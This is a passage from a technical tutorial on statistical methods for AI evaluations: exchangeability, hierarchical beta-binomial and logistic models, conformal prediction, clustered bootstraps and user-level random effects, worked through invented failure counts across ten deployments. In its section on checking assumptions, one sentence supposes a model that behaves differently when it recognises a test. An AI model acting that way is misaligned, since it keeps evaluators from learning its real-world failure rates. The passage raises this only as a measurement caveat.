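De Finetti's theorem doesn't specify the population distribution, and data from ten units may not be enough to determine it. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003) examined this problem in *Two-stage Bayesian models* for a German database of failures at nuclear plants. The units in their hierarchical model are plants, so longer records make each plant's estimated failure rate more precise but don't add units. With only about ten plants, the analyst's initial assumptions about the common distribution keep affecting the estimate for a plant with little data of its own, however long the other plants' records become.

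### Groups and grids

Units are often exchangeable only within groups. *Conditional exchangeability* is exchangeability among units that share the same values of stated characteristics, such as deployments in the same language. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) presents a broader idea, *partial exchangeability*, as the route to hierarchical models. In the ten-deployment example, the evaluator can swap two conversations within deployment 10 without changing the joint probability of the outcomes, but can't do the same with one conversation from deployment 10 and one from deployment 1, because each deployment may have its own failure rate. The usual hierarchical model also allows swapping whole deployments, each with all its conversations.

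A crossed design, in which every user does every task, has a different symmetry. Picture the results as a grid with a row for each user and a column for each task. Under *row-and-column exchangeability*, the evaluator can shuffle the rows and shuffle the columns without changing any joint probabilities, but cannot shuffle individual cells, because two cells in the same column share a task that may be unusually hard. David Aldous and Douglas Hoover independently proved the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for such grids, again on the condition that they could grow without limit. The outcome for user i on task j has the form

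Y_ij = f(a, u_i, t_j, e_ij)

where a is common to the whole grid, u_i belongs to the user, t_j to the task and e_ij to that one cell, and all of these are independent. The familiar model with a user effect, a task effect and a remainder is a special case. If everyone does the tasks in the same order and gets better at prompting along the way, the columns are no longer exchangeable, since the last task has an advantage over the first.

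### What a three-level model assumes

Evaluators who model conversations within users within deployments need a judgement of exchangeability at each level. The cases in the table are invented.

| Level | Assumption | A case that satisfies it | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations of one user | Their order and timing carry no information about failure | The evaluator samples separate conversations from one week, and the product has no memory and did not change | The assistant keeps notes between conversations, so one wrong note causes a series of failures |
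| Users of one deployment | Nothing known beforehand distinguishes one user from another | The evaluator samples users at random from a shop's customer list | Some of the users are security staff whose job is to make the model fail |
| Deployments | Nothing known beforehand distinguishes one deployment from another | The evaluator samples deployments at random from a register of all of them | The company includes three deployments because customers complained about them |

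Hierarchical models also assume that units are independent once the model has accounted for what they share. For the nuclear plants, Bunea and colleagues state this as two conditions. The first is that one plant's failure rate is independent of the other plants' rates and records, given the parameters of the common distribution. The second is that a plant's number of failures is independent of everything else, given its own rate. Several users who copy the same harmful prompt from an online forum would violate the first condition, because their failure rates would rise together. A flaw in the weights that only some deployments trigger could also violate it.

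The amount of data per unit can matter too. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the number of observations in a group is unrelated to how the group behaves. That assumption does not hold if a product's heaviest users have the highest failure rates.

The evaluator also needs to judge separately how units enter the sample. Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the ‘Histogram Theorem’, and population inference*, derives predictions for an unsampled member of a population from two conditions, exchangeability and "ignorability", which roughly means that being in the sample carries no information about the outcome. If only operators who are proud of their products volunteer, the evaluator may find ten similar deployments with low failure rates and still know little about the deployments whose operators did not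 volunteer. A random sample from a full list largely solves this problem if nobody can refuse.

### One deployment in another language

Whether deployments are exchangeable depends on what the evaluator knows, so two evaluators can correctly disagree about the same deployments. *Hierarchical Modeling*, an online tutorial, describes exchangeable contexts as ones the analyst expects to differ but cannot put in order. A practical test is to ask, before looking at any results, which deployment is likely to be the worst. An evaluator with a good reason to name one should not treat them all as exchangeable.

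Units can be exchangeable without being identical. The blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) makes this point in response to the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who objected in 1972 to treating schools as exchangeable because records showed that they differed widely. The post says that analysts can put what they know about the schools into the model as predictors. A commenter added that exchangeability depends on which information the analyst chooses to use. Someone who knows only that a clinical trial comes from a certain database can treat it as exchangeable with every other trial there, but after learning that it is a phase 2 trial, they should compare it with other phase 2 trials.

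*BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6* discusses a textbook problem about divorce rates in eight American states, including Utah and Nevada. Because the student doesn't know which rate belongs to which state, the rates are exchangeable, even if the student knows that Nevada was famous for quick divorces and expects one rate to be very high. If the first seven rates are ordinary, the student should expect the eighth to be unusual. Once the student learns which rate is Nevada's, the rates are no longer exchangeable.

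Suppose the evaluator knows that one of the ten deployments in Set B serves customers in Portuguese and the others in English, but not which one is Portuguese. The ten are still exchangeable. If the evaluator then learns that the Portuguese one is deployment 10, which had 22 failures, the ten are no longer exchangeable, because models often do worse in some languages than in others.

Adding language to the model as a predictor may restore exchangeability, now among deployments in the same language. On a suitable scale, the model for deployment j is

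rate_j = α + β × language_j + u_j

where language_j is 1 for Portuguese and 0 for English, and u_j is whatever else is peculiar to the deployment. The nine English deployments have an average failure rate of 1%, so deployment 10 is 10 points above them. But β and u₁₀ appear only as a sum, since no other deployment uses Portuguese. The data cannot show how much of the 10 points comes from the language and how much from deployment 10's instructions, tools or customers.

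Standard software could still report a convincing result. Among the English deployments, τ is about 1 percentage point. If u₁₀ comes from the same distribution as the others, the estimated effect of Portuguese is 10 points with a standard error of about 2.5. That small error depends entirely on assuming that deployment 10 has no peculiarities larger than those of the nine English ones. Without that assumption, the evaluator can say only that if language made no difference, the Portuguese deployment would still be the worst of the ten one time in ten. No result from a single Portuguese deployment could be stronger evidence by that measure. Testing two or three more Portuguese deployments would help far more than collecting another thousand conversations from deployment 10.

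### Choosing the comparison group

Lindley and Novick show how much can depend on the choice of comparison group with a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses when an analyst splits them up. Forty patients receive a treatment and 40 do not. These are the numbers who recover:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
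| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The treatment looks better overall but worse for men and women separately. Men recover more often than women with or without the treatment, and most of the treated patients were men, perhaps because the doctor distrusted the treatment and was reluctant to give it to women. Lindley and Novick judge a new patient to be exchangeable with earlier patients of the same sex who had the same treatment. If the new patient's sex is unknown and half of all patients are men, the chance of recovery is 40% with the treatment and 50% without it, so the doctor should not give it.

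They then use the same numbers in a different example. The treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. The white variety has the better yield overall but the worse yield among tall plants and among short ones. A grower should still plant the white variety, because height is partly a result of the variety, and growers who choose white also get its greater share of tall plants. The new plant is exchangeable with earlier plants of its variety in height and yield together, so the right comparison is between the overall yields in the bottom row of the table.

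The same choice comes up when an operator compares new instructions for a chatbot with old ones. Suppose the new instructions do better overall but worse in each of two groups of conversations. If the groups are expert and novice users, and the operator gave the new instructions mostly to experts, the fair comparison is within each group. If the groups are short and long conversations, and the new instructions make conversations shorter, the overall comparison is right. The results table would look the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to know how the operator assigned the instructions and what they affect. Lindley and Novick note that random assignment would have prevented the paradox in the medical example.

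For an eleventh deployment that will serve customers in Portuguese, the evaluator in Set B could use all ten deployments as the comparison group and predict 2%, or use only deployment 10 and predict 11%. Using all ten ignores the customers' language, while using only deployment 10 relies on a single case.

### Checking the judgement against the data

An evaluator who assumes exchangeability and never checks it cannot discover that the assumption is wrong. Another commenter on the 2022 post illustrates this with two sequences of 24 yes-or-no outcomes. Both contain 12 yeses, but these are scattered in the first sequence and consecutive in the second. Anyone committed to exchangeability must make the same forecast for the next outcome after either sequence. In an evaluation, the consecutive yeses might come from a faulty update that the developer later withdrew.

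In a *posterior predictive check*, the evaluator fits a model, uses it to simulate many new data sets and compares them with the real one. A simplified version for Set A and Set B is to simulate ten deployments that all have a failure rate of 2%. The worst deployment has seven or more failures in about two thirds of these simulations, so the 7 in Set A is unremarkable, but a count of 22, as in Set B, practically never occurs. Set B therefore rules out a common rate but not exchangeable rates. If the rates instead come from a beta distribution (a common choice for proportions) with the average and spread estimated from Set B, a count of 22 or more appears in roughly three simulations out of ten. The check uses only the counts, so its result doesn't depend on whether the worst deployment is the Portuguese one. To test whether language matters, the evaluator must compare the real and simulated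 data on something that depends on language, such as the gap between the Portuguese and English rates.

The evaluator can also leave out one deployment at a time, fit the model to the other nine and predict the missing one. Without deployment 10, the predicted rate for a new deployment is about 1%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points for the rate observed in 200 conversations. The actual rate of 11% is nearly eight standard errors higher, which is a strong sign that either deployment 10 doesn't belong with the others or the population distribution has a much longer tail than the nine suggest. A milder discrepancy would mean little, because one of the ten deployments has to be the worst.

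A third check compares the *residuals*, the differences between observed and predicted rates, with the deployments' recorded characteristics. If the residuals are mostly positive for deployments with account access or rise with the launch date, the model probably lacks a predictor. Such a pattern can arise by chance, so it helps to list, before testing, the characteristics likely to matter.

These checks cannot detect an unrecorded difference that leaves the spread of the rates looking ordinary. They also cannot detect a bias in how the ten deployments entered the sample, because the missing deployments have no residuals. An influence that raises every rate by the same amount looks like a higher average. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, all ten rates can be similar and still differ from the rates in real use.

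### Prediction without a population distribution

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume that the population follows a beta distribution or any other particular shape can use *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that give a range with a guaranteed chance of containing a new outcome. Suppose the evaluator will sample 200 conversations from an eleventh deployment. If all eleven deployments are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest failure rate. Before any testing, the chance that the eleventh will exceed all ten others is 1 in 11, or slightly less if ties are possible. The evaluator can therefore use the highest of the ten observed rates as an upper limit for the eleventh, which gives 3.5% in Set A and 11% in Set B. Such a limit holds at least 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time. A 95% limit needs at least 19 tested deployments.

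Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, extend the idea to a single observation from a new group, for example how many minutes an agent will take over one task in an eleventh deployment. Treating all 2,000 earlier tasks as exchangeable would be wrong, because tasks in the same deployment tend to resemble one another. Their method instead requires exchangeable groups and exchangeable observations within each group. It has four steps:

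1. Fit a rule that predicts the outcome, using some of the groups.
2. Measure how far the rule is off for each observation in the remaining K groups.
3. Give each of those K groups a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its observations, and assign the last 1/(K + 1) to an infinitely large error, which stands in for the unseen group.
4. For a 90% range, find the smallest error size that has at least 90% of the weight at or below it, and extend the range that far on either side of the prediction.

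The infinite error makes the range cautious when there are few groups. With K = 10, it has a weight of 1/11, or about 9%, so a 90% range has to extend to the 99th percentile of the errors from the ten groups, and a 95% range would have no limits.

After launch, the evaluator may have a few observations from the eleventh deployment. The original method cannot use them because the evaluator chose when to stop collecting them, so the new group's size is not comparable with the others'. Mallick and colleagues instead pick one of the larger earlier groups at random, assign its size to the new group, and drop the earlier group from the calculation. The method then uses half of the new observations to adapt the prediction to the deployment and the other half to help set the width of the range. The range keeps its guaranteed coverage if the group sizes are unrelated to how the groups behave.

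These guarantees hold on average over new groups, so a 90% range could be right for every task in nine deployments out of ten and wrong for every task in the tenth. Lee and colleagues offer a stricter version for data with repeated measurements of the same case. It limits such concentrated errors, but its ranges are wider when the prediction rule fits poorly.

Conformal methods depend on exchangeable groups as much as hierarchical models do. If all ten tested deployments are in English and the eleventh is in Portuguese, its chance of having the highest failure rate could be far more than 1 in 11.

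## Fitting a hierarchical model and reading its results

A component in a nuclear plant may go years without failing, so the plant's own records provide little information about how often the component fails. Records from many plants together contain plenty of failures, but the plants differ. Kaplan's *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data* (1983) addresses this by applying Bayes' theorem twice. The first stage uses the records of many machines to estimate a "generic" distribution of failure rates. The second combines that distribution with one machine's own record to estimate that machine's rate.

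Kelly and Atwood (2008) write in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, a practical guide from Idaho National Laboratory, that engineers used the method in risk assessments for a number of US utilities. They call it a "first cousin" of modern hierarchical analysis. It replaced each continuous distribution with a list of separate values, so analysts could compute sums instead of difficult integrals. Someone evaluating an AI model can follow the same two stages, with deployments in place of machines.

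### Two models for failure counts

The *beta-binomial model* is the simplest hierarchical model for counts of failures:

s_j ~ Binomial(n_j, θ_j)

θ_j ~ Beta(a, b)

The sign ~ means "comes from the distribution". The evaluator samples n_j conversations from deployment j and finds s_j failures, and θ_j is the deployment's true failure rate. The binomial line describes chance. Even if θ_j is exactly 2%, one sample of 200 conversations may contain two failures and another seven. The beta line describes variability. The true rates come from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, and the positive numbers a and b determine its average μ and its standard deviation τ:

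μ = a / (a + b)

τ² = μ(1 − μ) / (a + b + 1)

For a given average, a larger a + b means the deployments have more similar failure rates. When a is below 1 and b is well above 1, the distribution is highest near zero and has a long tail, so most deployments almost never fail and a few fail often.

The *logistic model with random effects* keeps the binomial line and replaces the beta line:

ln(θ_j / (1 − θ_j)) = α + βx_j + u_j

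u_j ~ Normal(0, λ²)

The left side is the log-odds of failure, also called the logit. It can take any value, so adding terms to it never produces a rate below 0 or above 1. α sets the level for a typical deployment. x_j is a recorded characteristic of deployment j, such as language, and β is its effect. The *random effect* u_j is whatever else is peculiar to deployment j. Random effects come from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of λ.

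The logistic model is easier to extend. If the data contain several users in each deployment, the evaluator adds a random effect for each user, and if every deployment received the same messages, one for each message. The model's parameters are harder to interpret, though. λ measures spread in log-odds, so it is not comparable with τ, and converting α back into a rate does not give the average failure rate. With no predictors, α = −4.64 and λ = 1.28 give an average rate of 2% and a τ of 3.2 percentage points. Converting α gives only 0.96%, which is the rate for a deployment with u_j = 0. The average is more than twice as high because a few deployments with high rates pull it up.

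### Fitting Set B by hand

An evaluator can fit the beta-binomial model to Set B with a pocket calculator using the *method of moments*, which means choosing a and b so that the model's average and variance match those of the data. The ten deployments had 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 8 and 22 failures in 200 conversations each.

1. The average rate is 40/2,000, so μ = 0.02 and μ(1 − μ) = 0.0196.
2. The variance of the ten observed rates, minus the part due to chance, gives the same τ² as in the planning calculation, 0.00104, so τ is 3.2 percentage points.
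3. Rearranging the formula for τ² gives a + b = 0.0196/0.00104 − 1 = 17.8. So a = 0.02 × 17.8 = 0.36, and b is the remaining 17.5.

The fitted distribution describes the population of deployments from which these ten came. Its median failure rate is about 0.65%, so half of all deployments have a rate less than a third of the average. About 22% have true rates above 3%, and roughly one in eight has a true rate above 5%.

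The second stage estimates each deployment's own rate. For a beta distribution the formula is very simple:

estimated θ_j = (s_j + a) / (n_j + a + b)

Partial pooling estimates each deployment's failure rate as if the evaluator had seen another 17.8 conversations there, containing 0.36 failures. The estimate is a weighted average of the deployment's observed rate and the overall rate of 2%. The weight on the observed rate is n_j/(n_j + a + b), which here is 200/217.8, or 92%.

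| Failures in 200 | Observed rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.62% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.08% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.54% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 3.84% |
| 22 | 11.0% | 10.26% |

With 200 conversations per deployment, pooling changes the estimates little, but it matters much more for a deployment with little data. If another deployment had two failures in its first 20 conversations, its observed rate would be 10%, but that rate would get a weight of only 53%, so the pooled estimate would be 6.2%.

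Pooling helps on average because an extreme observed rate is usually partly luck. But if deployment 10 is not exchangeable with the other nine, moving its estimate towards theirs is a mistake.

### Why an estimate of zero does not prove uniformity

For Set A, the estimate of τ² was slightly negative, which analysts treat as zero. The fitted model then gives every deployment a rate of exactly 2%, including the one with seven failures and the one with a single failure.

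Ten deployments with real differences can easily produce such data. The estimate would be zero or below about 40% of the time if the true τ were 0.5 points, and about 20% of the time if it were 1 point. A τ of up to roughly 1 point is compatible with Set A. If τ were 1 point, the middle 90% of true rates would run from about 0.7% to 3.9%, too wide a range for an operator to call uniform. The pooled estimate for the deployment with seven failures would then be 2.8% instead of 2%.

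Software often produces such zeros. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked people to choose between stories by reasoning models and stories by comparison models. Six of its statistical fits were *singular*, meaning that the software estimated a variance, here the variance between pairs of stories, as exactly zero. An estimate of zero means that the data are consistent with no variation between units. The evaluator needs an upper limit for τ to know how much variation the data are also consistent with.

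### Allowing for uncertainty about τ

The hand calculation estimates a and b and then treats the estimates as known, a shortcut called *empirical Bayes*. Ten deployments are too few to determine a and b that precisely. Maximum likelihood, another standard method, picks the values that make the observed counts most probable. For Set B it gives a = 0.60 and b = 29, so τ is 2.5 points instead of 3.2. The share of new deployments above 5% is similar under both fits, at 11% with maximum likelihood and 12% with the hand calculation, but the share above 10% is 1.8% with the first and 3.6% with the second.

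Both values fall within a wide range of τ, from about 1 to 8 percentage points, that is compatible with the ten counts in a likelihood calculation at the usual 95% level. The next table shows how much the results change with τ when the average is held at 2%.

| τ (percentage points) | Estimate for deployment 10 | Estimate for a deployment with no failures | New deployments above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
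| 1.0 | 6.6% | 0.99% | almost none |
| 2.0 | 9.3% | 0.39% | 0.6% |
| 3.2 | 10.3% | 0.16% | 3.6% |
| 5.0 | 10.7% | 0.07% | 6.0% |

A *full Bayesian* analysis uses all the combinations of μ and τ instead of choosing one row. The analyst first states a *hyperprior*, a probability distribution for μ and τ before seeing the data, then uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the combinations that fit the counts well. Every result is an average with those weights, so the intervals include the uncertainty about τ.

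A full analysis also settles whether to include deployment 10 when fitting the population distribution used to estimate its own rate, a choice the hand calculation leaves open. The hand calculation included it and gave an estimate of 10.3%. If the evaluator fits the distribution to the other nine deployments only, τ is 1.0 and the estimate falls to 7.7%. The estimate from a full analysis takes account of both the nine ordinary deployments, which make a small τ plausible, and deployment 10's own record, which is strong evidence against a small τ.

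A full Bayesian analysis sometimes offers a negligible gain over empirical Bayes. Kelly and Atwood analysed 23 records of nuclear plants losing their outside power supply. Empirical Bayes gave an average of 0.09 losses a year, with 90% of plants between 0.02 and 0.2. The full analysis gave the same figures to that precision, because the records left relatively little doubt about the population distribution. Kelly and Atwood add that full Bayesian intervals tend to be wider.

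Full analyses usually rely on *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a family of algorithms that move through the possible parameter values, visiting each region in proportion to its probability. The analyst runs the algorithm from several starting points and checks that the resulting sequences of values, called chains, settle on the same distribution. The power-loss example used a gamma distribution, which is used for failures per year as the beta is for proportions. Even after more than a million steps, two chains gave clearly different answers. The gamma distribution's two parameters had a correlation of 0.98, so the algorithm could hardly change one without changing the other. When Kelly and Atwood rewrote the same distribution in terms of its mean and relative spread, the chains agreed within a couple of thousand steps. An evaluator who skips this check may publish figures that depend on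 where the algorithm started.

### Which output answers which question

A fitted hierarchical model produces several intervals, and they can differ greatly in width. These are the 95% intervals for Set B under the beta-binomial model:

| Question | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average rate over all deployments of this kind? | 2% | 0.9% to 5.6% |
| What is the true rate in deployment 10? | 10.3% | 6.6% to 14.6% |
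| What is the true rate in a tested deployment with no failures? | 0.16% | 0% to 1.0% |
| What will the true rate be in a new deployment? | 2% | 0% to 11.5% |

The interval for the average comes from a likelihood calculation that accounts for the uncertainty about τ. Taking two standard errors either side of the estimate would give −0.1% to 4.1%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is probably too low. If many deployments are ordinary and a few are very bad, a sample of ten can easily include too few of the bad ones, which makes the estimated average too low.

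The other three intervals treat the fitted a and b as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow, especially the one for a new deployment. The ten counts are about five times less probable under a beta distribution with an average of 5% (a = 0.4, b = 7.6) than under the best fit, which is not enough to rule that distribution out. Under it, one new deployment in six would have a rate above 10%, compared with one in 28 under the hand-fitted distribution.

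More data would narrow the first three intervals but barely change the last, which mostly reflects real differences between deployments. An operator who used the interval for the average to forecast its own product's rate would expect at most 5.6%, but about one deployment in ten has a higher rate.

### What ten deployments cannot settle

With only ten deployments, the analyst's choices of the hyperprior and the shape of the population distribution still noticeably affect the results, however many conversations each deployment has.

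The two models for failure counts illustrate the effect of shape. The logistic model with α = −4.64 and λ = 1.28 has the same average and the same τ as the beta distribution fitted to Set B, but describes quite a different population:

| | Beta | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Median rate | 0.65% | 0.96% |
| Deployments below 0.1% | 26% | 4% |
| Deployments above 5% | 12% | 9% |
| Deployments above 10% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

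The estimated share of deployments that are almost free of failures is 26% or 4%, depending on a choice of model made for convenience. The estimated share with failure rates above 5% depends much less on that choice. It is worth fitting both models and treating any conclusion that holds in only one as unsettled.

Kelly and Atwood found a more extreme case in data on digital control equipment, where failure rates differed between sources by orders of magnitude. The average rate was 0.09 when they used a gamma distribution for the population. It was 1.1, about 12 times as high, when they used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The medians were close (0.011 for the gamma and 0.007 for the lognormal), as were the 95th percentiles (0.43 and 0.55). The lognormal average was about twice its 95th percentile because it was dominated by a very small number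 of extremely high rates. Kelly and Atwood suggest that the median may represent such a population better than the mean. That is reasonable for describing a typical unit, but an evaluator predicting the total number of failures still needs the mean and should say that the data barely determine it.

The choice of hyperprior changed the results for the same equipment data. An earlier analysis had used the data to set the allowed range for the lognormal distribution's spread at 1 to 3.5. That range excluded large values that the data supported, and the average was 0.29. When Kelly and Atwood allowed anything from 0 to 5, the average rose to 1.1. They advise against basing the hyperprior on the data and recommend plotting the fitted distribution of the spread. If the curve stops abruptly at the edge of the allowed range, the range is too narrow.

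The German and Swedish programmes that collect plant failure data use two-stage models as standard practice, even though the hyperprior's influence persists. Bunea and colleagues (2005) report that results from their computer program agreed well with the German results for various population distributions. They attribute the remaining differences to numerical details, such as where each program cut off the range of integration.

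### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built software for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the package and the reasoning behind it. The package fits logistic and beta-binomial models by MCMC, with levels for repeated attempts, questions, subject areas and AI models. Users check that the chains agree before reading any result, and they can compare statistical models by a score that estimates how well each would predict new data.

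In the first demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The fitted success rates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two areas, at roughly 65%. The simple average gives every question equal weight, while the model's estimate gives each area equal weight. Luettgau and colleagues say that the simple average overestimates performance, but it would be fairer to say that the two figures measure different things. An evaluator can also get the second figure by averaging the two area scores, without fitting a model.

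They also warn that conventional error bars are too narrow and invite overconfidence. But they compare conventional error bars of one standard error with Bayesian 95% intervals. Conventional 95% intervals for the same data run from 44.2% to 49.8% and from 83.1% to 84.9%, almost the same as the hierarchical ones. Pooling changes almost nothing because each area has thousands of questions. In the second demonstration, which compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, the hierarchical model also gives much the same differences as conventional tests.

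The package's example settings are worth checking before copying. In the first demonstration, the hyperprior for the spread between areas puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, while the two areas differ by about 1.8. The data outweigh this prior in the estimates for the two areas themselves, but not in the estimate of the spread, because two areas provide only one difference. By a rough calculation, the most probable spread is near 0.35, although the standard deviation of the two log-odds is about 1.3. This model's forecast for a third subject area would therefore be far too confident.

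The third demonstration makes the best case for the approach. GAIA is a set of 165 tasks for AI agents at three levels of difficulty, and four models attempted the tasks about ten times each at various settings. On most tasks an agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. The beta-binomial model predicted such data better than a binomial model with otherwise the same structure. In HiBayES the beta distribution's average depends on the AI model, the task, its difficulty and the reasoning effort, through a logistic formula, so the two models for failure counts become one:

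θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Here p is the average that the logistic formula predicts, and φ corresponds to a + b. The fit showed that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not clearly on hard ones. Those effects would have been hard to separate with conventional tests on averaged scores.

It is unsafe to treat two AI models as equivalent, as the paper does, if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts and another in 350 of 500. The first model's interval is roughly 23% to 77%, which contains the second's 66% to 74%, so they would count as equivalent under this rule even though their observed rates are 50% and 70%. To show equivalence, an evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then check that the interval for the difference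 excludes anything larger.

### Clustered standard errors and bootstraps

An evaluator who wants only the average and its uncertainty can often do without a hierarchical model. A *clustered standard error* allows for the grouping without assuming any shape for the population. For J deployments with N conversations in total and an overall rate of p,

SE = √(J/(J − 1)) × √(Σ_j (s_j − n_j p)²) / N

For each deployment, s_j − n_j p is the difference between the actual number of failures and the number expected at the overall rate. In Set B, the squares of these ten differences add up to 408. The square root is 20.2, and dividing by 2,000 and applying the small correction at the front gives 1.06 percentage points. This matches the standard error from the variance formula for averages over deployments.

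The *cluster bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty in the average by simulation. It draws ten deployments at random from the ten in the data, allowing repeats, keeps all the conversations from each, and calculates the average. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the averages as the estimate. The *hierarchical bootstrap* also redraws the conversations within each chosen deployment. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes both methods for texts grouped by author and notes that the hierarchical version is more conservative. In Set B the difference is tiny, 1.06 points for the hierarchical version and 1.01 for the cluster version, because the variation between deployments is much larger than the chance variation within them.

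Ignoring the groups can make standard errors much too small when each unit has many repeats. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, with each task's success probability anywhere from 0 to 1. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error 2.9 times too small for performance on tasks in general. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* compares all 325 pairs of agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line agents. Treating the 52,104 trials as independent makes the intervals half as wide as they are when the analysis accounts for tasks. With the wider intervals, 23% of the pairs could not be told apart.

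In other data the correction matters less. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, compared proposals in 200 groups, each with its own shared background literature. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but left the most common ranking of the models unchanged. Sometimes the correction affects only comparisons between models with similar scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, an exam with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For three pairs, accounting for the subjects changed the conclusion about whether the exam had enough questions to tell the models apart.

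The evaluator also has to cluster by the right factor. When *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* resampled pairs of stories, readers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o overall in at least 99.9% of the resamples. That apparent certainty disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between readers, either by resampling readers or by fitting a model with random effects. Each reader had judged several pairs, so a few readers with strong tastes could change the result. With crossed data like these, a model with a random effect for each factor is usually simpler than a bootstrap that handles both factors.

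Clustered standard errors are enough when the evaluator wants an average or a difference between averages, the data contain at least several dozen units, and no single unit dominates the result. Set B fails the last two conditions. A cluster bootstrap leaves out deployment 10 in 35% of its draws, and the failure rate in those draws averages only about 1%. The bootstrap can represent a population with more deployments like number 10 only by repeating that deployment, and it cannot represent a population with worse ones. It also gives no estimate for a deployment with little data and no forecast for a new one.

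### Four methods compared

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares these alternatives by applying four methods to question-answering benchmarks and one benchmark for agents. A "naive" confidence interval treats all results as independent. An item-level bootstrap resamples individual questions and ignores how they are grouped, while a cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups. The fourth method is a hierarchical Bayesian model.

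The two methods that ignore the grouping gave biased estimates of performance, which could lead evaluators to find significant differences between models where there are none. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. Hierarchical models were less biased on the question-answering benchmarks and the most stable on the agent benchmark, where their estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

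The stability result is expected, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. When data are scarce, a hierarchical model pulls each group's estimate towards those of the other groups and towards the hyperprior, so the estimates vary less from sample to sample whether or not they are right. A bootstrap makes no such adjustment, so its results are as erratic as the data. On a real benchmark nobody knows the true effect of reasoning, so a stable estimate could be consistently too small. Simulated data with known true rates would show whether the intervals contain the true values as often as they should.

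When groups differ in size, some of the reported bias may also reflect only a difference in the quantities being estimated. The researchers who ran the comparison also put all the models into the HiBayES package to encourage wider use, so an independent test would be welcome. Partial pooling is still the best-justified of the four choices for an evaluator with a handful of deployments and few conversations in each, provided they refit the model with a wider hyperprior and a different population shape and report how much the results change.

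## Measuring differences between users

The models fitted to Sets A and B describe each deployment by a single number, its failure rate. Describing a user takes at least two numbers, because people differ both in how well they do a task without an AI model's help and in how much they gain from that help. A company that confuses the two may credit its product for results that come from its customers' own skill, or assume from a good average that the product helps everyone.

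### Random intercepts and random slopes

Suppose people attempt tasks with and without a model, and let p be the chance that user i succeeds at task j. The logistic model with random effects becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + u_i + (β + v_i)x + t_j

Here x is 1 if the user has the model's help and 0 if not, α is the log-odds of success for a typical user without help, and β is the average benefit. The task effect t_j is positive for easy tasks and negative for hard ones. The *random intercept* u_i is how much better or worse user i does than average without the model. The *random slope* v_i is how much more or less user i gains from the model than average. Both come from bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations σ_u and σ_v. u_i and v_i may be correlated, for instance if weaker users gain more. If the evaluator compares several models, each user has a separate slope for each model.

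The average benefit β is a good estimate of any one user's benefit when σ_v is small, but when σ_v is large compared with β, some users may do worse with the model than without it. Slopes are differences in log-odds, so users with the same slope can gain different numbers of percentage points. A benefit of 0.45 raises a 50% chance of success to 61%, but a 5% chance only to 7.6%.

### Each user with and without the model

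An evaluator might compare two similar groups of people, one with a model and one without. In the group without it, half the people succeed on 30% of tasks and half on 50%. In the group with it, half succeed on 50% and half on 70%. The model might add 20 points for everyone, or it might lift the weaker users from 30% to 70% and do nothing for the stronger ones. Both groups' results would be the same either way, however many people take part. The evaluator learns the average benefit but not how much it varies between users, because the results of someone who always has the model depend only on the sum u_i + v_i.

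To estimate σ_v, the evaluator has to observe the same people with and without the model, on several tasks in each condition. The tasks must differ between conditions because people remember what they have already solved, and assigning them at random keeps the easier tasks from collecting in one condition. Varying the order of the conditions helps separate the model's effect from practice and fatigue. If each user in a comparison of several models tries only one, the evaluator likewise cannot tell whether a successful user is suited to that model or would succeed with any of them.

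### Users who choose their own tasks

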